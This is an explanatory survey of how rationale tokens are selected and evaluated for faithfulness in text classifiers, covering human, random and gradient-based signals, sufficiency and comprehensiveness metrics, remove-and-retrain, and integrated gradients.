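# Choosing tokens for faithful rationales in text classification: human, inverted, random and gradient-based signals

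## What a rationale is and where a selection signal enters

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), computes a probability for each label and predicts the most probable one. Given the review "The plot is thin but I loved every minute!", a classifier might assign "positive" a probability of 0.93. A rationale is a subset of the input tokens that a person or a procedure presents as the reason for the prediction. For this review, it could be "loved every minute".

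Most classifiers in this field are neural networks built on a pretrained language model such as BERT. As the network processes a text, its representation of each token absorbs information from the other tokens, so the representations don't directly show which words produced the answer. Choosing the tokens for a rationale therefore requires a selection signal. The term also covers whatever determines which tokens a model should learn to rely on in training. Possible signals include a human annotator's highlights, the inverse of those highlights, random choice, and a score computed from the model's gradients.

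### Early work

Rationales were introduced to text classification as extra information for training classifiers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to learn more from each labelled example, and reasoned that annotators who have just classified a review already know why they chose its label. One of the researchers highlighted the words and phrases in 1,800 film reviews that gave reasons to see or avoid the film. The team then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase removed, and trained a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, to be less confident about the copies than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking the reasons roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four annotators they timed.

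Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a system to select rationales without human-annotated examples of them. One neural network, the generator, picks words from the text, and a second, the encoder, predicts the label from those words alone. The two train together on a loss that penalises wrong predictions and long or scattered selections. On beer reviews with a separate rating for appearance, 96% of the words the generator picked for that rating were in sentences that human annotators had tagged as about appearance. A comparison model based on attention, the weights with which a network combines its token representations, reached 81%.

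By the end of the 2010s there were many such methods, each tested on different data with different measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) put seven datasets with human rationales into one format and proposed common metrics for agreement with humans and for faithfulness to the model.

### The recurring datasets

Later experiments repeatedly use three of the ERASER datasets (Movies, MultiRC and e-SNLI), along with SST and HateXplain. In the table below, the HateXplain figures come from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) and the rest from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020).

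| Dataset | Texts and labels | What people marked | Average text length | Amount marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (also called IMDb) | 2,000 film reviews: positive, negative | Words and phrases supporting the label | 774 words | 11% |
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | About 9,600 snippets of film reviews: positive, negative | The sentiment of every phrase | 19 words | 35% |
| e-SNLI | About 569,000 sentence pairs: the first entails the second, contradicts it, or neither | Words in one or both sentences | 21 words | 25% |
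| MultiRC | About 32,000 combinations of passage, question and answer: true, false | Sentences needed to answer the question | 322 words | 23% |
| HateXplain | About 20,000 social media posts: hateful, offensive, normal | Words and phrases, in hateful and offensive posts only | 23 tokens | About 5.5 tokens per marked post |

"Human" rationales come from different procedures in different datasets. In SST, annotators rated the sentiment of each phrase rather than highlighting reasons, and Carton and colleagues used a heuristic to turn the strongly rated phrases into rationales. In e-SNLI, the highlighting rules depended on the label, and for a "neutral" pair annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. In HateXplain, two or three people highlighted each hateful or offensive post, so anyone who wants a single rationale per post has to merge their choices.

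Under the Movies guidelines, annotators did not have to mark everything. When DeYoung and colleagues later had some reviews marked exhaustively, the highlighted share was 19%, compared with 9% in the original training reviews. A word outside a Movies highlight may therefore still be good evidence for the label. The shares are also approximate. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) followed the same procedure for SST in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* and report 46%.

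### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Faithfulness is how well a rationale reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what humans consider the reason for the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that treating the two as the same is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. The worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

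In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, for example, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 500 film reviews and edited the punctuation in half of them, so that sentences in positive reviews ended in exclamation marks and sentences in negative reviews ended in question marks. A BERT classifier trained on these reviews had an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum, on test reviews with the same pattern and 0.00 on test reviews with the pattern reversed.

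Suppose this classifier reads "The plot is thin but I loved every minute!" and answers "positive". The rationale "loved every minute" is plausible but almost certainly unfaithful, because the classifier follows the punctuation whenever it conflicts with the words. The rationale "!" is faithful, though no human would accept it. But the same classifier scored 0.83 on reviews with their original punctuation, so it had also learned something about the words. Faithfulness depends on the particular prediction, so a rationale that misdescribes the model on one review may describe it well on the next.

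People cannot tell whether a rationale is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal correct answers, but the highlights would show nothing about how the classifier worked. Researchers instead test faithfulness on the model itself, for instance by checking whether the predicted probability stays high when only the rationale remains (sufficiency) or falls when the rationale is removed (comprehensiveness). Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and would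 rather ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

Accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly, is a property of the classifier and can change independently of both. Tsukamoto and Li (2026), in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, trained BERT on HateXplain to predict the label and the human highlights together, and varied only the rule for merging the annotators' highlights. When they averaged the highlights, accuracy was 69.7% and the model's token scores agreed with the human rationales at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they kept every token that any annotator had marked, accuracy fell to 67.6%, while agreement rose to 0.87 and comprehensiveness improved from 0.49 to 0.57. These are single training runs, so the two-point loss of accuracy could be noise, but the rise in agreement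 is much less likely to be.

### The four signals

A human rationale is the set of tokens that annotators highlighted as justifying the label. It contains information about the task but not about the model, because the highlights in a review stay the same whichever classifier processes it.

The inverted annotation consists of every token the annotators did not highlight for the human rationale. In the example, it is "The plot is thin but I" and the exclamation mark. It is usually much longer than the human rationale, covering almost nine tenths of the text in Movies, which complicates direct comparison between the two.

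A size-matched random selection removes that complication. It contains as many tokens as the rationale it is compared with, but they are drawn at random. In the example, it could be the three tokens "plot", "I" and "every". Some researchers draw from the whole text, while others, including Herrewijnen and colleagues, avoid the human highlights where they can, which makes the control partly an inverted selection.

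A gradient-based signal comes from the classifier. The gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token. Researchers use it to compute an attribution, a score that estimates each token's influence on the output, and take the highest-scoring tokens as the rationale. For the classifier that had learned to follow punctuation, a good attribution would give the exclamation mark the highest score.

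### Three places where a signal can act

The most familiar use of a selection signal is to explain a prediction that a trained classifier has already made from the whole text. The signal changes neither the classifier nor its prediction. The selection succeeds if the selected tokens are the ones the classifier relied on.

A signal can also choose the only text that a second classifier sees, as in a select-then-predict model. The selected tokens then have to carry enough information to determine the label. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out that the scores guiding the selection need not be faithful to the model they came from, because the second classifier can use only the tokens it receives. They acknowledge that this leaves open why the system chose those tokens and how the classifier used them.

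Finally, a signal can serve as a training target. Explanation regularisation adds a loss that pulls the classifier's attributions towards a target set of tokens. The classifier still reads the full text, and the signal is absent at test time. A target is useful if training with it produces a classifier that does better on new texts. That improvement doesn't show that the classifier relies on the target tokens, and *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) concludes that earlier work overstated the effect of regularisation on this reliance.

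Because the requirements differ, success in one place is weak evidence of success in the others. Zaidan and colleagues found early on that their highlights helped a classifier that also learned from the full reviews. But a classifier trained on the highlights alone did worse than one trained on the ordinary reviews, and worse even than one trained on reviews with the highlights removed. The highlighted phrases marked the evidence well but were too short to teach a classifier everything it could learn from a review.

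Random tokens are a poor basis for people to classify a text, but they can help when used to train a classifier. Jain and colleagues asked people to label film reviews from selected words only. People got 99% right with human rationales and 65% with scattered random words, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when Herrewijnen and colleagues used random tokens as a training target, the classifiers often improved about as much as they did with human rationales. A poor selection does much less harm in training because the classifier still reads every word. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the added loss acts as noise that reduces overfitting, and that much of the benefit doesn't depend on which tokens the target contains.

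Kamp and colleagues looked for a link between two of these uses across six datasets and four language models. They expected rationales that preserve the prediction well on their own to also make good training targets, but the results did not support this.

### Ablation studies

An ablation study changes or removes one component of a system, holds everything else fixed and measures the difference. For selection signals the component is the signal: the experimenter swaps human rationales for random tokens, or gradient scores for human rationales, and keeps the classifier, the data and the number of selected tokens the same. (The word has a second use in this literature. Researchers also speak of ablating tokens when they remove them from an input to test faithfulness.)

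DeYoung and colleagues' results on Movies are a small ablation of this kind. They kept one classifier and ranked its input tokens in several ways. Attention weights agreed best with the human highlights, at 0.42, followed by gradients at 0.39. LIME, a method that perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, scored 0.28, barely more than the 0.26 of random scores. The order of the three methods reversed when they removed the top-ranked tokens and recorded the average drop in the predicted probability, where a larger drop indicates a more faithful ranking. The drop was 0.19 for LIME, 0.14 for gradients and 0.13 for attention. Since the classifier was the same throughout, its accuracy cannot explain any of these differences.

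Removing randomly ranked tokens also lowered the probability, by 0.06. Removing any words from a review does some damage, so a drop of 0.13 means less than it would if random removal had no effect. Training needs the same comparison. If a classifier trained towards human rationales beats one trained without any target, the gain could come from the highlights or merely from having an extra loss. Training a third classifier towards the same number of random tokens separates these explanations. Only the margin over that classifier is evidence that the annotators' choice of words mattered.

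## Measuring whether a rationale is faithful

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two formulas define sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Write x for the full text, r for the rationale, and f for the probability of the class that the classifier predicted from the full text. In the form that DeYoung and colleagues gave them, the formulas are:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

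Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.93 for "The plot is thin but I loved every minute!", 0.90 for "loved every minute" alone, and 0.40 for the text without those words. The sufficiency of this rationale is 0.03 and its comprehensiveness is 0.53. Both are good scores, because low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness count in a rationale's favour. (The text without r is the inverted selection, so inverting a rationale swaps its two scores.)

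A rationale can do well on one metric and badly on the other. If a review praises a film five times, one piece of praise may be enough for the classifier to predict "positive" confidently, but removing it changes little because the other four remain. Either score can be negative. On MultiRC, the words that LIME ranked highest had an average sufficiency of −0.08, so the classifier was, on average, more confident with those words alone than with the whole passage.

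Rationale length has to be fixed before any comparison, because a rationale containing the entire text gets a perfect score on both metrics. When attribution scores are continuous, the experimenter has to decide how many of the top tokens to keep. DeYoung and colleagues propose keeping as many as the average human rationale in the dataset contains. They also compute the metrics for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, so that the score doesn't depend on one cut-off. In an average Movies review, the top 1% is about 8 words and the top 50% is about 387.

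Like the comprehensiveness scores in the previous section, the averaged sufficiency scores mean little unless they are compared with those of a random ranking. On Movies, attention, gradients and LIME all scored between 0.09 and 0.11, far better than random scores at 0.33. On e-SNLI, gradients scored 0.47, hardly better than random scores at 0.49, and attention was worse than random at 0.58.

### Normalising against an empty input

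A classifier produces a probability even when it receives no text, and this baseline affects both metrics. Suppose two classifiers each give "positive" a probability of 0.93 for the full review and 0.83 for the rationale. Both rationales then have a sufficiency of 0.10. But if the first classifier gives "positive" 0.50 for an empty input and the second gives it 0.80, the rationale raises the first classifier's probability by 0.33 and the second's by only 0.03.

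Carton and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the null difference, f(x) − f(empty), which is the total change in probability that the text produces. Their normalised metrics amount to:

normalised sufficiency = (f(r) − f(empty)) / (f(x) − f(empty))

normalised comprehensiveness = (f(x) − f(x without r)) / (f(x) − f(empty))

They limit both to the range from 0 to 1. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for ordinary sufficiency. In the example, normalised sufficiency is 0.33/0.43 = 0.77 for the first classifier and 0.03/0.13 = 0.23 for the second.

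Their clearest case of a misleading raw score comes from WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments that people labelled as personal attacks or not. A harmless comment contains no attack to highlight, so its human rationale is often empty. The classifier also predicted "no attack" for an empty input, so the raw probability for the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." fell by only 0.03 when the classifier saw the rationale alone. That looks like excellent sufficiency, but after normalisation, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input.

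Normalisation can also show that a difference is real. On FEVER, a dataset of claims that Wikipedia passages support or refute, raw comprehensiveness differed between the two classes, and normalisation removed most of the gap. On Movies and MultiRC, a similar gap remained after normalisation, so the classifier's default prediction could not explain it.

The correction is less reliable when the full text and the empty input produce nearly the same probability, because the denominator is then close to zero and small fluctuations change the score a lot. The scores also depend on when training stops. Carton and colleagues found that the scores kept changing from one pass through the training data to the next, even after accuracy had settled. The training data also probably contained no empty inputs.

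### Cut-up texts are unlike the training data

That last problem applies to nearly every input these metrics use. For a classifier trained on complete reviews, eight scattered words or a review with words removed are out of distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. The probability may fall because the rationale has lost something important, or because the remaining text is unlike the training data.

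An image experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from about 77% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

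Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to one common account of the problem. They argue that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that the probability fell because the experimenter replaced some tokens. Their concern is that arbitrary factors can determine how the model responds to the replacement. They imagine a sentiment classifier trained on single words, and an experimenter who explains its predictions by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Because that token never appeared during training on the task, the classifier's output for it depends on the random starting weights, the pretraining and the training settings. Every explanation is calculated from that arbitrary output, so people who expect explanations to reflect what a model learned from data would misread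 the result.

The size of the problem depends on the removal operator, the method used to remove tokens. Hase and colleagues compared five operators on SNLI (the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI builds) and SST-2 (the two-class version of SST). Each operator removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens, so differences in accuracy came from the operator.

| Operator | What happens to a removed token | Result with ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers |
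|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | It keeps its position, but the network cannot attend to it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | The special mask token takes its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | It disappears and the text becomes shorter | Up to 4.7 points less accurate than attention masking (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent it | Up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
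| Marginalisation | A language model proposes replacements, and the classifier's outputs are averaged | Often more than 10 points less accurate than the best operator |

This ranking does not hold for every kind of model. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text containing mask tokens, but models trained to predict the next word, such as GPT-2, were not. In a later test on GPT-2, described below, rationales that did better than most random selections when tokens were deleted did worse than nearly all of them when tokens were masked, because masking made the outputs degenerate.

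### Retraining the classifier

One remedy is to also train the classifier on texts with tokens removed. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Robustness to missing tokens improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operators almost disappeared.

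Training classifiers on cut-up texts changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the researchers tried many random rationales for each text and kept the one with the highest comprehensiveness. The average score of the rationales they kept was 0.56 for ordinary classifiers and 0.32 for those trained on cut-up texts. Strange inputs pushed ordinary classifiers towards a probability of 0 or 1 more easily, which made rationales look more decisive than they were.

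Even the ranking of methods could change with the classifier. On SNLI, Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME with ordinary classifiers (0.12 against 0.20) but worse sufficiency with the retrained ones (0.31 against 0.27).

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same idea, which it calls masked fine-tuning, and adds a check that each masked text is in distribution for the model. It masks the most important tokens in steps, recomputes the importance scores after each step, and counts a method as faithful only if performance falls further than with random masking. Both approaches produce a classifier that is easier to test, but neither can correct the scores of a classifier that the experimenter cannot retrain.

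Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution method by removing the features it ranks highest and training a new model. Hooker and colleagues used each method to rank the pixels in every training and test image. They replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with an uninformative value, trained a network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. They did this five times for each method and percentage. If accuracy falls faster than it does after random removal, the method has found informative features. The basic gradient methods they tested did no better than random ranking, while two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better.

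ROAR tests a newly trained network, so it measures the data as well as the model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that a score from a series of retrained models indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. For the classifier that had learned to follow exclamation and question marks, a faithful method would rank the punctuation first. If the punctuation were removed, a new classifier would learn sentiment from the words, and accuracy might fall so little that ROAR would give the method a poor score.

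A subtler example comes from Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration, which used a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they began removing the informative features, and they present this as the correct result. But all 16 features share a source of noise, and the original model did rely on the 12 uninformative ones, because a least-squares model uses them to subtract that noise from the other four. Retraining therefore misidentified the features this model used, although it correctly showed which ones contain information about the label.

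Redundant features cause a related difficulty, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is removed. To address this, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their method, Recursive ROAR, masks some of the top-ranked tokens, retrains the classifier, ranks the remaining tokens again with the new classifier and repeats. They tested four importance measures on eight datasets with two kinds of classifier, and found that a measure's faithfulness depended on both the classifier and the task, so they could not recommend any measure in general.

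*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is also persistently biased towards blurry attributions, which spread importance over neighbouring features. It is unclear how much this matters for text, where a neighbouring word can have a completely different meaning.

### A random yardstick

Another approach takes less compute. It leaves the classifier unchanged and compares the effect of removing each rationale with the effect of removing random tokens in the same way. If strange inputs lower the probability by themselves, removing random tokens should lower it too.

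Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, made this proposal after an unexpected result. They trained BERT classifiers on six sets of reviews and tested each on reviews from its own source and from two others. They ranked tokens with five attribution methods and computed normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, averaged over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In many cases the scores were higher on out-of-domain data, although they had expected explanations to become less faithful there as the classifiers became less accurate.

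The random baseline often rose along with the scores of the attribution methods. One example is DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Random selection scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's margin over chance was 0.04 on all three datasets, so its scores were higher on SST and IMDB because removing any tokens disturbed the classifier more there.

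In other cases the margin over random tokens was zero or negative. When Chrysostomou and Aletras took a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested it on pantry products, random tokens had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, while attention scored 0.22 and DeepLift 0.25. They recommend using an attribution method out of domain only if it beats random selection, and treating a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness.

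Some increases remain after subtracting the random baseline. Scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, beat random selection in every comparison. For a classifier trained on SST, its comprehensiveness margin over random selection grew from 0.20 on SST to 0.31 on IMDB. IMDB reviews are much longer than SST snippets, so the larger margin could reflect text length as much as the change of source.

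### The ICE test

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) turns the comparison with random tokens into a statistical test. In its example, a model classifies the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78, and attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. Testing this rationale takes four steps.

1. Measure how much of the prediction the rationale preserves. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and with an empty input it is 0.50. The normalised score retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. Apart from the limits at 0 and 1, this is Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency.
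2. Draw 50 random sets of tokens, each as large as the rationale, and compute their retention with the same removal operator.
3. Compute the win rate, the share of random sets that the rationale beats. If it beats 46 of the 50, the win rate is 92%. A rationale no better than chance would win about half the time.
4. Compute a p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance. It is one plus the number of random sets that equal or beat the rationale, divided by 51.

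Basu and Chakraborty describe the 92% as strong faithfulness. But four random sets did at least as well as the rationale, so the p-value is 5/51, or 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is partly because the phrase is so short. Ignoring the commas, it has only ten possible pairs of words, so we would expect about five of the 50 random draws to be the rationale itself. A single short text can provide little evidence, and win rates over many texts are more informative.

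Their main experiment covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets and six other languages. For each dataset they took 500 texts, ranked the tokens by attention or by gradients, and kept the top 20% as the rationale. They used two removal operators on the remaining tokens. Deletion leaves only the rationale. Text replacement, which they call retrieval infill, fills the gaps with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. This keeps the input's length and appearance natural, but the new words can also affect the prediction. In the "gorgeous" example, the win rate falls from 92% under deletion to 44% under replacement.

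The choice of operator made an equally large difference in some of the full results:

| Model, dataset and signal | Win rate under deletion | Win rate under text replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

Testing Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI with deletion alone would suggest that attention is slightly more faithful than gradients. With text replacement, attention did worse than chance and gradients did as well as before. On the long reviews of IMDB, replacement produced higher win rates for most models, probably because deleting 80% of a review damages it so badly. The 44-point gap is an extreme case, since the median gap across the 21 attention results on the three datasets of shorter texts was 1.7 points. Basu and Chakraborty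 recommend reporting results for both operators and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and signal had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. In the examples that Basu and Chakraborty examined, gradients gave the highest importance to a word such as "a" at the start of the sentence and ignored the adjectives. They call such results anti-faithful. But half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals they report for other settings extend up to 5.5 points on either side, so many of these rationales may be no worse than chance. Only two win rates were below 40%, both with gradients: GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and DeepSeek on the news-topic dataset AG News (39.1%).

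The win rates also depend on choices unrelated to the attribution method. For GPT-2 on German texts, gradients beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2% when the rationale was the top 10% of tokens, but lost by 42.0% to 66.6% when it was the top 50%. On e-SNLI, the win rate of gradients for GPT-2 was 14.7% with one prompt wording and 68.6% with another. GPT-2 labelled only about a third of the pairs correctly with either prompt, which is what guessing among three labels would give, so its predictions may have depended little on what the sentences said.

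Smaller classifiers, the kind used in most work on rationales, also gave weak results. With BERT on IMDB, the test was significant for 57% of the gradient rationales and 33% of the attention rationales. On e-SNLI, BoolQ and MultiRC, it was significant for none of the rationales from gradients, attention, LIME or integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the text).

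For three of the language models, Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether rationales that overlapped more with human highlights had higher win rates. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model and both signals. This supports measuring faithfulness and plausibility separately, although all the texts came from e-SNLI, where the highlighting rules differ by label. The result also concerns only one side of faithfulness, because retention is measured on the rationale alone. A high win rate does not show that the prediction would change without those words.

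### When the criteria disagree

Better baselines and operators would not make all the metrics agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an artificial model that has four input features, here called A, B, C and D. Its output for the full input is 1.00. Three rationales of two features each score as follows:

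| Rationale | Output with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Sufficiency ranks the pair B and C first, while comprehensiveness ranks C and D first. Both rank A and B last, even though removing A alone lowers the output by 0.60, four times as much as removing any other single feature. A third criterion, infidelity, compares an attribution's scores with the changes in output when the experimenter perturbs the input. If the perturbations are single-feature removals, infidelity ranks A and B first. The criteria disagree because they measure different things. The example contains no noise or unfamiliar inputs, since the model's output is defined for every combination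 of features.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that faithfulness in general requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but leaves open what the explanation is supposed to be accurate about. A reader may take a rationale to mean that the prediction depended on these words, or that these words were enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading and sufficiency the second. On this view, experimenters should choose the metric according to how people will use the rationale, and defend that choice. If a moderator wants to know whether a post would have been flagged without a certain phrase, for example, comprehensiveness is the relevant measure. (The framework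 covers only tests that keep the model fixed, so ROAR falls outside it.)

Their case study shows that the intended use may narrow the choice without settling it. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one.

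Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail if either factor were enough for the 4 points to apply. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so the notice would list neither. The same problem arises when a review praises a film twice, because the classifier may still predict "positive" after either phrase is removed.

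## Scoring tokens with gradients

A neural classifier represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 in the standard BERT model). To score the tokens of a text, the experimenter first picks the output to explain, usually the logit of the predicted class, which is the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then computes the derivative of that output with respect to every number in every embedding. Each derivative measures how fast the output would change if that number increased slightly.

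Each token now has a gradient as long as its embedding, but a ranking needs one score per token. The simplest methods take one forward and one backward pass:

- **Gradient norm** measures the size of the gradient, for example by adding up the absolute values of its numbers.
- **Gradient × input** multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

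Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.5). Its gradient norm is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and its gradient × input is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The norm is large because the output is sensitive to small changes in this embedding. Gradient × input estimates how far the output would fall if zeros replaced the embedding, assuming the output changes at a constant rate along the way. It is small here because the two terms, 0.6 and −0.5, nearly cancel.

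A token's gradient × input score can also be negative, which means the token counts against the predicted class. In "The plot is thin but I loved every minute!", a good attribution for "positive" would give "loved" a positive score and "thin" a negative one. Ranking by signed scores selects the evidence for the prediction, while ranking by absolute scores selects the most influential tokens in either direction, so "thin" could enter the rationale. Removing "thin" would probably make the classifier more confident, which would lower the rationale's comprehensiveness. A gradient norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

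### Saturation and redundant evidence

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates a weakness of gradients with a small network that computes F(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2). Suppose each input represents a token, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning absent. When both tokens are present, the sum is 2 but the output is capped at 1. A tiny change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients and both gradient × input scores are 0.

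Removing one token doesn't change the output either, because F(0, 1) and F(1, 0) are also 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The tokens are like two phrases of praise in a review, either of which is enough for the classifier to predict "positive".

The example combines saturation with redundant evidence. Saturation means that the output has reached a plateau, where gradients are zero. This can happen with a single input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, though removing x would lower the output to 0. Methods that remove one token at a time also fail when evidence is redundant.

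Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a path instead of at one point. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The score for input i is:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the input's distance from the baseline. In the two-token example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 1, so each token scores 0.5.

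The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), here 1 − 0 = 1. For text, each number in a token's embedding gets a score, and the token's score is their sum. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

Two methods can produce attributions with the same correct total but divide it differently among the inputs. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x1. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be introduced, assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They defend the straight path used by integrated gradients as the only path that always treats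 interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give corrected versions based on different axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

A reader also cannot tell from the scores of 0.5 that either token alone would have been enough. A rationale containing only one of them has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value. Including both tokens raises comprehensiveness to 1.

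### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output logit among the tokens, working backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its share, called relevance, to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's value of 10 came from contributions of 8 and 2, and its relevance is 5, its inputs receive 4 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the network's bias terms absorb.

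*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP, despite its different procedure, reduces to gradient × input when all the network's activation functions are piecewise linear. LRP can therefore fail in the same way. If a network computes the two-token function as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), LRP assigns all the relevance at (1, 1) to the constant 1 and none to either token.

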